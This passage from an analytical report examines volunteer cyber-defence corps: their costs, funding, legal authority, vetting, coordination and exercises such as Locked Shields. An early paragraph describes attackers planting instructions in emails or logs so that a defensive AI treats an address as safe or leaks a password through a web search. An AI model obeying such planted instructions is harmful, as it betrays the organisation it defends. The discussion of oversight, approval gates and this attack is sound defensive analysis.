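Running a model locally keeps data within an organisation's own network. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant on a single Nvidia machine at the university, so names and internal addresses did not leave its network. However, a local model is weaker and sometimes more expensive. Casoria and colleagues calculated that at typical alert volumes, a company's own AI hardware costs more than the time it saves is worth. They assume that one suitable processor costs $8 an hour, which would come to about $70,000 a year if it ran continuously. A volunteer corps could rent a processor just for incidents, but it would have to test the arrangement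 beforehand.

Attackers can also target the defenders' AI. They might hide an instruction in an email or log file, such as one to treat a certain address as safe, and a model that reads it may follow the instruction. CSIS warns that such instructions can make a defensive system reveal confidential information or act against its owner. Responders are especially exposed because their work is largely reading files an attacker has touched.

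The university's assistant could look things up but could not change any system, so a failed run only wasted time. But read-only access does not prevent every leak. If an agent can search the web, a hidden instruction might make it include a password in a search query.

Letting an agent change the network is riskier still. It might lock out the town's only administrator for working at an unusual hour to stop the attack. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) saw both advantages and problems in automating incident response. But an agent that waits for approval at three in the morning loses the speed that justified using it. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few reversible steps without approval, such as disconnecting a laptop, and to require a person's consent for deleting files, resetting passwords or stopping a public service. The volunteers should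 also know how to switch the agent off.

### Which tasks grow with each organisation

AI and extra volunteers matter most for tasks where the work grows with the number of organisations. The tasks in the cases so far differ greatly in how much work each additional organisation adds.

| Task | Example | Volunteer work for each additional organisation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating an attack and restoring systems | State cyber corps | Days or weeks | Number of available teams |
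| Auditing a network | State corps, DEF CON Franklin | Hours or days | Visits, preparation and follow-up |
| Connecting a utility to monitoring | Water Watch Center | Probably hours, once | Installation, then staff to act on alerts |
| Warning the owner of an exposed system | DIVD | Minutes or less | Owners who do not act |
| Publishing a checklist or model security plan | Finland's response force, Ohio | Almost none | Readers who do not follow it |
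| Repairing shared code | curl | None | Number of reports, and owners who do not update |

The gap between Franklin's 21 utilities in almost two years and DIVD's half a million warnings in one year reflects this difference more than any difference in skill or effort. Volunteers can also move a task down the table, as Johnson in Wilder did when she taught neighbouring towns what Franklin's volunteer had shown her.

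The work of repairing shared code grows with the number of flaws but hardly at all with the number of users. AI-assisted reports can therefore overload a project such as curl even if no additional organisation asks for its help.

### Can prevention reduce the load enough?

Optimists can argue that volunteers do not have to match attackers incident by incident. Many attacks use exposed systems and reused passwords, so one warning campaign or code repair can prevent more incidents than a corps could handle in a year. Halving the number of incidents this way would reduce each volunteer's workload as much as doubling the model corps's membership. AI makes this work cheaper, as the British trial showed, and lets less experienced people take part. Companies that offer subsidised models are also removing one of the main costs.

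The weakness of this argument is that the tasks that take volunteers the least effort leave the final step to the organisation. Staff at the utility have to install the update, answer the email or disconnect the modem, and small organisations often have nobody to do it. Attackers do not need this cooperation and can repeat a successful method against thousands of targets.

Volunteers can take that final step themselves, but their workload then grows again with each organisation they help. Suppose an audit takes four people two days, or 64 hours in total, and halves a town's annual chance of a serious attack from 5% to 2.5%. If responding to an attack takes 160 hours, the audit saves the corps an average of four hours a year. The corps would need 16 years to recover the time it spent on the audit, although the town would benefit much sooner because it also avoids the damage from an attack.

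If AI shortens the audit to 16 hours by listing the town's exposed systems and drafting the repair plan, the corps recovers its time much sooner, in four years. If automated attacks also raise the yearly risk to 10%, it recovers its time in two years. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest using AI first to shorten audits and choosing the towns most at risk. A corps could begin with towns that have old systems on the internet and a technician who can maintain the repairs after the volunteers leave.

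## Who pays for volunteer defence

Volunteer cyber units pay their members little or nothing, but they still need money for office staff, background checks, training, equipment, insurance and travel. Much of that money comes from grants and gifts that last a few years at most. Using AI to shorten audits would free some of the volunteers' evenings, but someone would still have to buy the tool, schedule visits and answer calls from towns.

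### What unpaid work costs

The 2019 law that created Ohio's Cyber Reserve gave the adjutant general $100,000 to run it in fiscal year 2020 and $550,000 in 2021, according to Samsel's *Ohio Creates ‘Cyber Reserve’ To Respond to Ransomware Attacks Across State*. Samsel reports a plan for five teams of ten people, which would put the 2021 funding at $11,000 per volunteer. The amount per volunteer is lower for two older programmes.

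| Programme | Yearly money | Volunteers | Money per volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Cyber Reserve, 2021 | $550,000 | 50 planned | $11,000 |
| Wisconsin Cyber Response Team, about 2022 | Nearly $600,000 | 216 | About $2,800 |
| DIVD, Netherlands, 2025 | €285,880 | 172 | About €1,660 |

These sums cover different things, so they don't show which programme is most efficient. Ohio was still setting up its teams. Wisconsin's figure is federal grant money for courses and equipment and excludes other running costs. DIVD's scanning requires little travel.

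The largest known budget is $1.15 million a year, for a state corps that StateScoop does not name. If that corps were the size of the model corps, with 200 members each giving eight hours a month, it would receive 19,200 hours of work a year at about $60 an hour, even though nobody draws a wage.

AI tools would add little to such a budget. OpenAI normally charges a licence fee of $15 per user a month, which it currently waives for American governments. For 200 volunteers, the fee would come to $36,000 a year, plus usage charges. Office staff are harder to do without. Michigan's corps, for example, fell behind on its background checks.

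### The Berkeley estimates

The Berkeley guidebook on state programmes, published in May 2026, estimates that a state cyber corps generates $1.4 million to $7.5 million in economic value a year, a regional security operations centre $1.1 million to $2.6 million, and a university clinic $12,000 to $150,000. Menna, the lead researcher, told StateScoop that the aim was to give legislators hard numbers and shift the conversation from risk to money.

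Help Net Security calls these amounts "gross" value, which normally means value before subtracting the programme's costs. The distinction matters most at the bottom of the range. A corps that cost $1.15 million and generated $1.4 million in value would have a net value of only $250,000, a return of 22%.

The best case in the press reports is the corps with the $1.15 million budget. It estimated that it had provided services worth $20.1 million over four years, and StateScoop gives the return as 747%. However, four such budgets add up to $4.6 million, which gives a much lower return:

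(20.1 − 4.6) ÷ 4.6 = 3.37, or 337%

A 747% return would require the four years to have cost about $2.4 million in total, or $590,000 a year. StateScoop does not explain the gap. The corps may have started with a small budget and reached $1.15 million only recently, since Ohio's funding also grew quickly at first, or the calculation may have left out some costs. Unless the corps publishes its annual spending, 337% is the safer figure, which would still be an excellent return.

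Both percentages depend on the corps's own estimate of what its services were worth. StateScoop quotes the phrase "total service value", which suggests that the corps listed its services and put a price on each. The press reports do not give the source of those prices. The estimate of $20.1 million over four years comes to about $5 million a year. If a year's services took 19,200 hours of work, each hour was valued at about $260. That is believable for emergency work by a forensics specialist but seems high for teaching clerks to recognise fraudulent email.

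### The price of a service and the loss it prevents

The market price of volunteers' work does not measure how much damage they prevented. In the earlier example, a 64-hour audit cuts a town's yearly chance of a serious attack from 5% to 2.5%. If a security firm charged $200 an hour, the audit's market price would be $12,800. If an attack would cost the town $1 million, the audit prevents an average loss of $25,000 a year for as long as the repairs last. The market price would be the same if the town's technician never made the repairs and the audit prevented nothing.

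Neither amount is money the state saves. A town that could not have afforded the firm would have gone without an audit, so the volunteers did not save anyone $12,800. Similarly, valuing a corps at $5 million a year does not mean that legislators can cut $5 million elsewhere.

*The Unspoken Guardians of the Internet* (Horan, Stoop and Feldhusen, 2026) separately estimates the market price of services from a sample of nonprofit security organisations and the losses those services help prevent. It puts the market price of services from Access Now, a digital rights group, at $15 million and the losses it helps prevent at $1.23 billion, 82 times as much. For the CyberPeace Institute, which matches corporate volunteers with charities, the paper gives only a market price, between $1.9 million and $6.4 million.

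The estimates of avoided losses are much less certain than the prices. Horan and colleagues base them partly on the damage from past incidents and call them ballpark figures. The estimates also depend on an assumption about how many attacks would have succeeded without the organisation's help, which nobody can observe. The study was commissioned by Common Good Cyber, an initiative that promotes nonprofit security work and would welcome large numbers. The Berkeley figures are more modest and, if they are indeed prices, probably more useful to a budget office.

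### State budgets

A state government is the most natural funder of a state corps because it also directs the work. The amounts are small for a state. Aspen Digital's examples of state spending include New York's $2.5 million to help water utilities meet new minimum standards and Indiana's partnership with two universities that assess hundreds of local governments.

State funding is vulnerable because prevention is hard to justify to legislators. If an audit works, nothing happens, and a legislator looking for savings sees a programme with few incidents to report. Virginia's chief information officer, Michael Watson, told a conference that he looks for "that one thing" each official cares about most. For a state treasurer, that might be borrowing costs, since the Berkeley guidebook argues that good security can help a state keep or improve its bond rating. Volunteers are also most likely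 to need money when tax revenue is falling, because towns cut their own technology budgets then too.

### The federal grant that ran out

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 and gave it $1 billion over four years. The programme requires states to direct 80% of the money to local governments. Federal money therefore reached many of the organisations that volunteers help, but slowly. StateScoop reports that by August 2024, almost three years after the law passed, the programme had funded 839 projects worth $172 million in 33 states and territories. About a quarter of that money went to identity projects, such as controlling who can log in.

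Towns or their states also had to contribute. In the last grant year, the programme offered $91.75 million and required at least 40% of a project's cost to come from non-federal sources, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes* (2025). For a $50,000 project, a town or its state had to find $20,000. Governments that applied together paid 30%, and only four island territories were exempt. Such a rule discourages the poorest places, which most need both grants and volunteers.

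Tennessee's chief information officer gave a House subcommittee the most detailed account of what one state bought with its grants (Darby, 2026). Tennessee received about $21 million over four grant rounds and kept 5% for administration. With the rest it protected 89,684 computers and other devices, trained 21,236 local employees, and paid for firewalls and outside help for places without IT staff. Organisations that assessed their own security three years running improved their scores by an average of 19.2%. Those organisations were probably more committed than others, and nobody compared them with towns that received nothing, so the grants may explain only part of the improvement.

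Much of Tennessee's protection is software that watches devices for signs of attack, and the state buys it by subscription. Darby warned that local governments would lose it without further funding. An intrusion that the software might have caught on the first evening could then reach volunteers a week later as a ransomware case. GAO's *DHS State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that several states were already worried about sustaining their projects once the grants ended. Some officials hoped the grants would be renewed, while others planned to use different federal grants or their governments' own money.

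Congress let the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program lapse at the end of September 2025. The law that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026 but provided no new money (StateTech, 2025). Its legal authority then expired again, according to MeriTalk. The PILLAR Act, which would fund the programme until 2033, advanced in the House but not in the Senate. In June 2026, a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, more than three times the amount for the programme's last funded year (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*). The federal government had also withdrawn part of its funding from MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre that served 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators.

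In early November, state technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the programme, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Their prospects improved after the midterm elections. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) quotes Bennie Thompson, the likely next chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, promising to extend the programme and do more for water utilities. The Department of Homeland Security had only temporary funding, which ran until 11 December.

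Renewal alone would not make funding arrive faster. Darby asked Congress for a separate emergency fund that could approve requests in days instead of months. A state corps could use it to pay for hotels, spare equipment and a few weeks of contractors after a widespread attack, when its annual budget is too small and a normal grant would arrive long after the work was over.

### Donors, companies and insurers

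Private donors can act faster than Congress and can pay for things governments have not tried. Craig Newmark first funded the Water Watch Center, and his foundation supports a wider network of groups that help community organisations. The risk is that many projects depend on one person's priorities. Horan and colleagues point out that nonprofits rely on a mix of fees, grants, sponsorship and donations, which makes their survival and independence uncertain. DIVD's managers, for example, now work without pay.

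Technology companies have more money to give. Aspen Digital reports that Google has put more than $20 million into American university clinics, which would be about $600,000 each if spread evenly over the 33 clinics it counts. A clinic would need four years to generate that much value at the top of Berkeley's range, and 50 years at the bottom. This comparison is harsh on clinics, because the guidebook describes them as better at training future specialists than at defence, and the range may not include the benefits of a student's later career.

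Much corporate help, including most of OpenAI's billion-dollar programme for small defenders, comes as free or discounted products. A corps cannot use a discount on a model to pay the coordinator who introduces a volunteer to a water utility. The company can also end the offer after volunteers have built their procedures around the product. A corps that accepts such help should ask for a fixed term and keep its records in a format that other tools can read.

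Insurers benefit directly from volunteers' work because shorter outages mean smaller claims. Several American states help fund volunteer fire companies through a tax on fire insurance premiums, and a state could tax cyber insurance the same way. But uninsured towns, which need volunteers the longest, would contribute nothing. If the tax raised premiums, more towns might also drop their cover. A small charge on water bills would reach nearly everyone, but utilities have already gone to court over security rules, partly because they feared higher bills.

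Some states are building cyber risk pools, in which public bodies share the cost of attacks. Pools have good reason to pay for audits because they keep the savings when members have fewer incidents. But a single flaw that exposed many members at once could use up a pool's funds, just as it could overwhelm a volunteer corps.

### Paying open-source maintainers

A state that funds a corps mostly helps its own towns, but money for an open-source project helps everyone who uses the software, including competitors and foreign governments, so each user can leave others to pay. One example is NLnet Labs, a Dutch nonprofit that writes free software for the internet's address system. Horan and colleagues put the market price of its services at $10 million to $13 million. They estimate that $150 billion to $800 billion of economic activity relies on it and a second nonprofit. That activity would not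 vanish if NLnet Labs closed, because users would pay for a replacement, at some cost and risk.

Germany treats shared code as public infrastructure. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a government fund in 2022, pays projects for agreed maintenance work. In 2023 it awarded €1 million to GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme, started in 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft and pays for security staff at important projects. The main evidence of their effect is the work they have paid for, and it is much harder to tell how many attacks that work prevented.

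AI companies have become donors to open-source security as their models produce large numbers of flaw reports for maintainers to handle. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its model. By November, maintainers had 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws from Anthropic alone. The $4 million would provide about $900 for each flaw, perhaps a day of a specialist's time, though the donations were not meant only for those repairs and some of the reports need no repair. Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash, although maintainers were mainly short of people to check the results.

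Money also takes time to add capacity. After the XZ attack, few projects would let a newly hired stranger approve changes, so new staff need months of supervised work before they reduce anyone's workload. A grant adds capacity fastest when it pays people the project already trusts to do during working hours what they now do at night. A one-year grant may not persuade someone to leave a good job, which is an argument for the multi-year funding that Horan and colleagues recommend.

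### Europe's paid reserve

The European Union hires private companies to help with major cyber incidents. They form the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the Cyber Solidarity Act, which has been in force since February 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve and will spend €36 million on it over three years, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

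For a hospital or power company to get help from the Reserve, its national CSIRT or crisis authority must send a request, which ENISA assesses. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that EU institutions and certain partner countries can also request help. Each company that provides the help must pass a check on who owns and controls it, much as a volunteer must pass a background check. If a country does not need its contracted help for an incident, the company can do preventive work instead, so the money isn't wasted.

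The Reserve's budget is a modest €12 million a year for a union of 27 countries, or about €444,000 per member state, which is less than Ohio budgeted for its volunteers in 2021. If an expert cost €1,500 a day, €12 million would buy 8,000 days of work. That would cover 400 incidents that each took a four-person team one working week, but only 40 that took ten times as much work, and the Reserve is meant for the larger incidents.

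According to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*, the Reserve was due to be fully operational by the end of 2025. ENISA has described the rules but has not announced a deployment, so there are no response times to compare with those of volunteers. In principle, the Reserve's advantage is that its companies are contracted to respond, whereas many volunteers may decline. But it covers only significant and large-scale incidents in critical sectors, so a village with a locked payroll server would probably still need volunteers.

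The two can work together, as long as they do not rely on the same specialists. Local volunteers could contain the damage and save the evidence during the first day, while the national authority writes its request and the company's team travels.

### The free-labour objection

Critics can object that volunteers make it easier to underinvest in security. If a volunteer replaces the factory password on a water utility's pump controller for free, the council can put off hiring a technician and the state can put off funding one. The manufacturer pays nothing, although it could have made every buyer choose a new password at installation. Similarly, a television maker can build curl into its products and leave the security reports to a team it doesn't pay.

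Supporters of volunteering mostly accept this. CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations* describes an earlier report by Menna and Sarah Powazek, also of Berkeley, in which they urge companies to make simpler products that are secure without the customer's effort, and states to take over much of the security work through shared services. Volunteers would fill the remaining gaps. Menna has also said that the country needs more commercial security providers and that volunteers should not displace them.

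Their other reply is that small organisations cannot wait for those reforms. Powazek argues that doing nothing leaves them to face foreign states alone. This is convincing for a town under attack today, since refusing to help would punish its residents for decisions made by a manufacturer or a legislature. It is a weaker defence of a permanent arrangement, because each attack that volunteers prevent may reduce the pressure for reform.

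The evidence is mixed on whether volunteer units discourage governments from paying for security. In the Netherlands, public bodies took up scanning after DIVD had started it, but the state let its subsidy to DIVD end. Texas has a volunteer corps and is still spending heavily on professionals, so having volunteers does not always stop a state from paying for professionals. Nobody has compared security spending in states with and without a corps, and the results would be hard to interpret because states that set one up may have cared more about security from the start.

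The objection that volunteers replace paid staff is strongest when the work is routine. Volunteers who provide extra help during rare attacks are not taking anyone's job. But checking alerts every night, handling applications and sorting ten bug reports a day are constant, predictable needs. If a programme relies on volunteers for such work year after year, they are doing work that an employer would otherwise have to pay for.

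A volunteer corps could record how many hours it gives each organisation and what a firm would have charged, then present the total to the council or legislature as a cost it will have to meet later. Aspen Digital recommends better hand-overs, in which volunteers help an organisation find lasting support from a managed service or a regional centre. As large customers, states also have some power over manufacturers. If volunteers repeatedly find the same default password on controllers at different utilities, the state can refuse to fund more of those controllers until the manufacturer removes it.

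## Vetting, authority and coordination

A funded coordinator must still decide which volunteers may enter a victim's network, what they may do there and who answers for mistakes. It is best to settle these questions before an attack, because a mayor whose payroll has just failed may agree to terms without examining them.

### Permission to enter a network

Svantesson and Haataja point out that volunteers are generally not exempt from the laws against hacking unless, for example, the police have authorised their work. Volunteers therefore depend on the victim's consent, which protects them only while they stay within its limits.

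A town can authorise work on its own servers but usually not on a neighbour's. If a volunteer follows an intruder from the town hall's file server to a machine the town shares with the school district, the volunteer needs the district's permission before opening the district's files, and perhaps the hosting company's too. A useful agreement specifies the systems, the permitted actions, the end date and an official who can widen the permission at night. It also distinguishes permission to inspect a system from permission to change it, since a mayor who agreed to an investigation may not have agreed to a shutdown.

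The town can enforce these limits by giving each volunteer a temporary account that reaches only the agreed systems and by logging everything done with it. If the attack has disabled the system that creates accounts, the team may have to use the administrator's account, and a second person can then watch and write down each command.

According to Svantesson and Haataja, some public bodies could not accept volunteers because their insurance policies required the insurer's own contractors to respond to any incident. A coordinator can ask towns to check their policies in advance and get the insurer's written approval for the volunteers' first steps, such as disconnecting machines and saving logs.

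### Damage, evidence and personal data

A volunteer who wipes the wrong disk may have to compensate the victim. Ohio and Michigan give their volunteers immunity from some negligence claims. Svantesson and Haataja argue that a state that benefits from volunteers should protect them, in some circumstances by indemnity, a promise to pay any compensation they owe. If a volunteer negligently destroys a town's database, immunity blocks the town's claim and leaves it with the loss, whereas indemnity lets it recover the money from the state. Indemnity would probably make small towns more willing to accept help, but the state has to budget for it.

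Careless repairs can also destroy evidence, a worry that kept Michigan's corps out of some incidents. Before repairing a disk, responders normally copy it, compute a hash to reveal any later changes to the copy, and record everyone who handles it. When many towns need help at once, responders may not have time to copy every disk. The police and the coordinator can agree beforehand which machines matter most as evidence, so that volunteers can start restoring the others immediately.

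During an investigation, volunteers may see residents' tax records, medical notes or private messages. Svantesson and Haataja recommend non-disclosure agreements, but note that the law restricts the use of such information even without one. Volunteers should keep the data on the town's own equipment where they can, because every copy on a personal laptop gives thieves another chance to steal it. Svantesson and Haataja also want volunteers to receive psychological or legal help if they come across disturbing material or become targets themselves.

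### Infiltrators and salespeople

A background check can find a criminal record, but it may miss someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last month, or a patient attacker like the one who won the trust of XZ Utils' maintainer. Coordinators therefore have to keep monitoring members after admitting them. Warning signs include requests for passwords that the task does not require, logins after a deployment has ended and bulk copying of files that nobody asked for. A town can also plant a file of false passwords and set an alarm that sounds when someone tries one. The alarm justifies suspending access and asking questions, but it does not prove bad intent, because a confused or curious volunteer might also trigger it.

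Volunteers who are looking for customers are harder to recognise, because their sales pitch can resemble good advice. An analyst employed by a monitoring company may honestly conclude that a town needs monitoring. A corps that excluded everyone who works for a security firm would lose many of its best members. A more practical rule would require volunteers to declare their employers and forbid them to recommend those employers' products. The coordinator would then give the town the names of several suppliers. A corps could also bar a volunteer's employer from selling to the town for a year, though in a region with only two security firms this would leave the town with little choice.

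Svantesson and Haataja suggest that someone who misbehaves in one volunteer force should be excluded from all of them. Otherwise, someone expelled from a state corps could join a charity's programme. But a shared exclusion list could spread a false accusation from a business rival or an angry official. Programmes could suspend an accused volunteer's access at once and make the exclusion permanent only after the volunteer has had a chance to answer the allegation.

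### Open and closed groups

Svantesson and Haataja distinguish closed groups, which admit members individually and often bind them by contract, from open groups, which anyone can join. The Ohio Cyber Reserve and Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit are closed. Ukraine's IT Army is the only strictly open group in their study. Glimt, a forecasting site run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, is nearly open, because anyone can sign up and nobody has to answer its questions.

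Most groups have a leader who gives orders directly, whereas the IT Army and Glimt publish tasks for volunteers to choose from. Work inside a victim's network requires vetted members under direct command, because two teams that change the same firewall without coordinating can lock each other out. A public task list could also show attackers which town's server is still unprotected.

Svantesson and Haataja argue that governments can often word tasks so that volunteers can carry them out even if an enemy reads them. For example, a government could ask people to update their home routers or report websites that imitate a town's payment page. Publishing the list of tasks also makes it harder for a government to misuse its volunteers in secret.

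Another suggested safeguard is the rule that volunteers who go beyond the list are not acting as members and lose any legal protection that membership gives. This rule helps to settle who is responsible afterwards, but it will not stop a stranger from doing damage. Organisers of an open group may not know whether some of its volunteers are children.

### Estonia's doctrine of June 2026

Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose a much more centralised approach. They argue that most countries now face more attacks than they can defend against, so a state should decide in advance which services must not fail and plan its defenders as one national workforce with six layers.

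| Layer | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Citizens | People who can recognise phishing, deepfakes and false official channels |
| Education | Security graduates, and security training for engineers, lawyers and administrators |
| Professionals | The national response team, monitoring centre, regulators and forensic specialists |
| Cyber reserve | Military or civilian reservists who exercise with the permanent staff |
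| Support for small organisations | Basic tools, guidance and shared services |
| Allies | Rare specialists whom several countries share |

Planning the layers together is meant to stop separate budgets from competing for the same staff. It could also show planners which experts they have counted twice, but not if they only add up six totals.

Raieste and colleagues value reservists more for their joint exercises with the response team, the regulator and the operators of essential services than for their numbers. They want reservists to be "trained, trusted, and known" before a long campaign of attacks begins. A reservist who has practised on a water company's test network will need less explanation during a night-time emergency. The need for joint training also limits the reserve's useful size, because the response team has time to train with only so many people.

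The doctrine would give defenders a legal right, granted in advance for specific conditions, to act quickly on systems inside the country. Courts could review its use afterwards, and data-protection law would still apply in full. Within preset rules, AI could contain incidents with minor consequences without waiting for a person. Raieste and colleagues acknowledge that a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze a payment system. A court could later rule a disconnection unlawful, but patients would already have missed their treatment, so the limits set in advance matter more than the review.

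The ten authors include the head of Estonia's national cyber security centre and other government officials, bank staff, and two managers from the technology company Nortal. The first author runs Nortal's public-sector business, and the doctrine recommends work that such a company could sell, including modernising old government systems. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs offers the paper as a contribution to debate in Estonia and among its allies. The proposal gives no target size or budget for the reserve and reports no test of whether the arrangement works better than any other.

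### The Cyber Resilience Corps

The Cyber Resilience Corps is a network that connects American volunteer programmes. It does not command them and has no response teams of its own. The University of California, Berkeley, and the CyberPeace Institute launched it in 2024 with more than $2 million from Craig Newmark's foundation. CyberScoop's *Inside a new initiative to lend cybersecurity volunteers to organizations* lists DEF CON Franklin, the university clinics and part of CISA among its partners.

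The organisers planned to map where volunteers work and what kinds of organisation they help, and had counted thousands of volunteers by the launch. Adrien Ogée of the CyberPeace Institute estimated that up to 200,000 people might volunteer, based on the size of the security workforce and the share of Americans who do voluntary work. This is an optimistic upper limit, because people who already volunteer elsewhere may not want to volunteer in computer security as well.

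The Corps later opened a website that matches people with programmes and helps organisations find them. CyberScoop reports that volunteers had asked for this because they did not know who else was doing similar work. A shared site may also make strangers' offers more believable. Ogée recalled that an offer of free services from "a bunch of hackers" had "sounded pretty shady", so the institute sought endorsements from better-known names.

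Being listed on the site does not guarantee a programme's quality. Aspen Digital concedes that quality varies and wants established programmes to share templates with newer ones. The organisers try not to seem "top-down", which makes it easier for independent groups to join but leaves the Corps unable to send a team to one town instead of another. States can supply some of the missing direction. Help Net Security reports that Texas, Wisconsin and New Jersey are connecting their own programmes and sharing threat intelligence.

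### Forty municipalities in one night

Suppose that at 1 a.m. an automated attacker starts exploiting a flaw in local governments' document management software. By 6 a.m., 40 municipalities have locked files. In 4, the attack has reached systems that control water or emergency calls. Another 10 can't pay benefits, and the remaining 26 have lost only their office systems. Enough reservists or volunteers are available for 12 teams.

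The Estonian doctrine does not name an office for every decision, so the table also draws on Estonia's existing arrangements. The American column describes a state that has its own corps and uses the Cyber Resilience Corps to find other programmes.

| Decision | Estonia under the doctrine | American state |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking requests | National cyber security centre, using tiers fixed in advance | State emergency managers or cyber office, while independent programmes rank their own calls |
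| Activating teams | Commander of the Defence League, at the centre's request | Governor or responsible department for the state corps, while other programmes decide for themselves |
| Sharing indicators of the attack | National CERT | State cyber office and MS-ISAC |
| Letting AI isolate machines | Authorised defenders, under rules set by law | Each municipality, usually by contract |

Estonia would have settled most of the ranking before the attack. The doctrine's top tier covers functions the country cannot lose for more than a few minutes, such as water control and emergency lines. Benefits are in the next tier, for functions that can be disrupted for hours or days. Local-government back offices are in the lowest tier, where the state promises only its best effort. The four municipalities with water or emergency problems would get the first teams, and eight of the ten that can't pay benefits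 would get the rest.

The tiers are less helpful for the other 26. Raieste and colleagues consider the failure of one lowest-tier organisation tolerable, but warn that many failing together can contribute to a wider crisis. With forty municipalities affected, about half the country's total, someone at the national centre might have to overrule a list that puts each town hall's office systems last.

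In the American state, emergency managers could rank requests in much the same way, but only for the teams they control. A charity's volunteers might restore a museum's website while a water utility waited. They are free to make that choice, but the state can plan around it only if they report where they are working.

Activation could delay both responses. In Estonia, the centre would have to send the Defence League a request, unless the two had already agreed on a standing request for attacks of this size. The American state could look for more people on the Corps's site, but a coordinator who first opened it that morning would still have to check the volunteers and arrange agreements with the towns. Volunteers from another state might also lack the legal protection they have at home. The site is more useful months before an attack, when the state can find suitable programmes and settle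 these terms with them.

The first team to examine a server may find indicators, such as a malicious file or address, that other municipalities can search for in their own systems. The CERT or state office should check these indicators before sharing them, because one wrong address could lead forty municipalities to block a legitimate service. In the American state, independent programmes might not be on the official mailing lists, so the Corps could forward the state's warning to all its partners. However, CyberScoop's reports mention only a map, a matching site and the exchange of good practice.

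Authorities have to decide before an attack whether an AI tool may isolate office computers. In Estonia, one rule could give that permission for every municipality, whereas in the American state each municipality would have to give it. If nobody had asked beforehand, one official phoning forty mayors for 15 minutes each would need ten hours. The state could avoid this by putting the permission into the agreement that municipalities sign when they join its programme. Raieste and colleagues also prefer a contract clause to a legal power wherever the clause can achieve the same containment.

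Svantesson and Haataja would make volunteers' powers depend on the situation, with separate levels for at least peace, a severe threat to society and armed conflict. Any extra powers would have to be necessary, proportionate and temporary, which guards against a permanent expansion of emergency powers. But someone would have to decide, possibly in the middle of the night, whether an attack that locks forty town halls out of their systems, for example, is a severe threat. If the rule depended instead on the consequences of isolating a machine, the defence tool could act before anyone had classified the crisis.

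The Estonian approach is better suited to the first hours, when a few teams must go where an outage is most dangerous. The American network could do more for organisations that are not high on any national list, and some of the 26 town halls might get help sooner if a nearby university or nonprofit had people free. Independent programmes can also keep working if an attack disables the coordinating office. Svantesson and Haataja note that state-level units tend to respond faster and know local systems, while a national force can draw on more experts but may face more bureaucracy. Because Estonia is small, it can combine national command with local knowledge more easily than the United States could.

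### What Locked Shields shows about mixed teams

Locked Shields, the annual exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, is the largest test of how people from different employers and countries defend networks together. NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations that year. According to the University of Tartu, the defenders play rapid reaction teams sent to help a fictional island country under attack. Like a volunteer corps, they have to protect somebody else's systems.

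Recent exercise results show that volunteers, academics and company staff can defend a network together under pressure. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that the winning team's defenders included seven employees of the Latvian telecoms group LMT. In the preliminary round that March, a joint team from the University of Tartu and Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit came first of 16 for the second year running, according to the University of Tartu (2026).

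The Locked Shields 2025 results do not show that mixed teams perform better than others. All 16 teams in the main exercise were multinational, so the ranking cannot compare them with teams from a single country. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) says that the organisers had redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience. A high score therefore partly measures cooperation, which makes it weak evidence that cooperation improves defence.

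Teams also have more time to prepare for an exercise than volunteers would have before being sent to a town hall in a real emergency. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports that Romania's participants, who formed a team with Ukraine and Moldova, had a training and familiarisation phase from 13 to 21 April before two days of attacks. They worked on legal and communication problems as well as technical ones, which is useful practice for a crisis in which mayors need advice on what to tell residents.

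Smeets and Achberger, researchers at ETH Zurich, add that the exercise ends after three days with a winner, whereas real cyber operations continue and rarely produce a clear victory. The exercise therefore cannot show whether volunteers would still turn up in the third week. It is also unclear how much participants learn. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that measured learning at Locked Shields and at the centre's Crossed Swords exercise, describes the evidence for such learning as often anecdotal and unvalidated.

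This uncertainty matters for the Estonian doctrine, which values the reserve mainly for its exercises. Rain Ottis, who co-wrote the doctrine, has been on the organising team of Locked Shields throughout the series, according to his slides, *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024). He knows the exercise unusually well but also has a reason to think highly of it.

The centre has started to include AI agents in its training. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that they took part in that year's Crossed Swords, which practises offensive operations. A defensive exercise could use similar agents to attack 40 simulated town halls at once, with only 12 teams to defend them. The organisers could time each decision, from the first request for help to the first isolated machine, and count how often the AI disconnected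 something the town needed.
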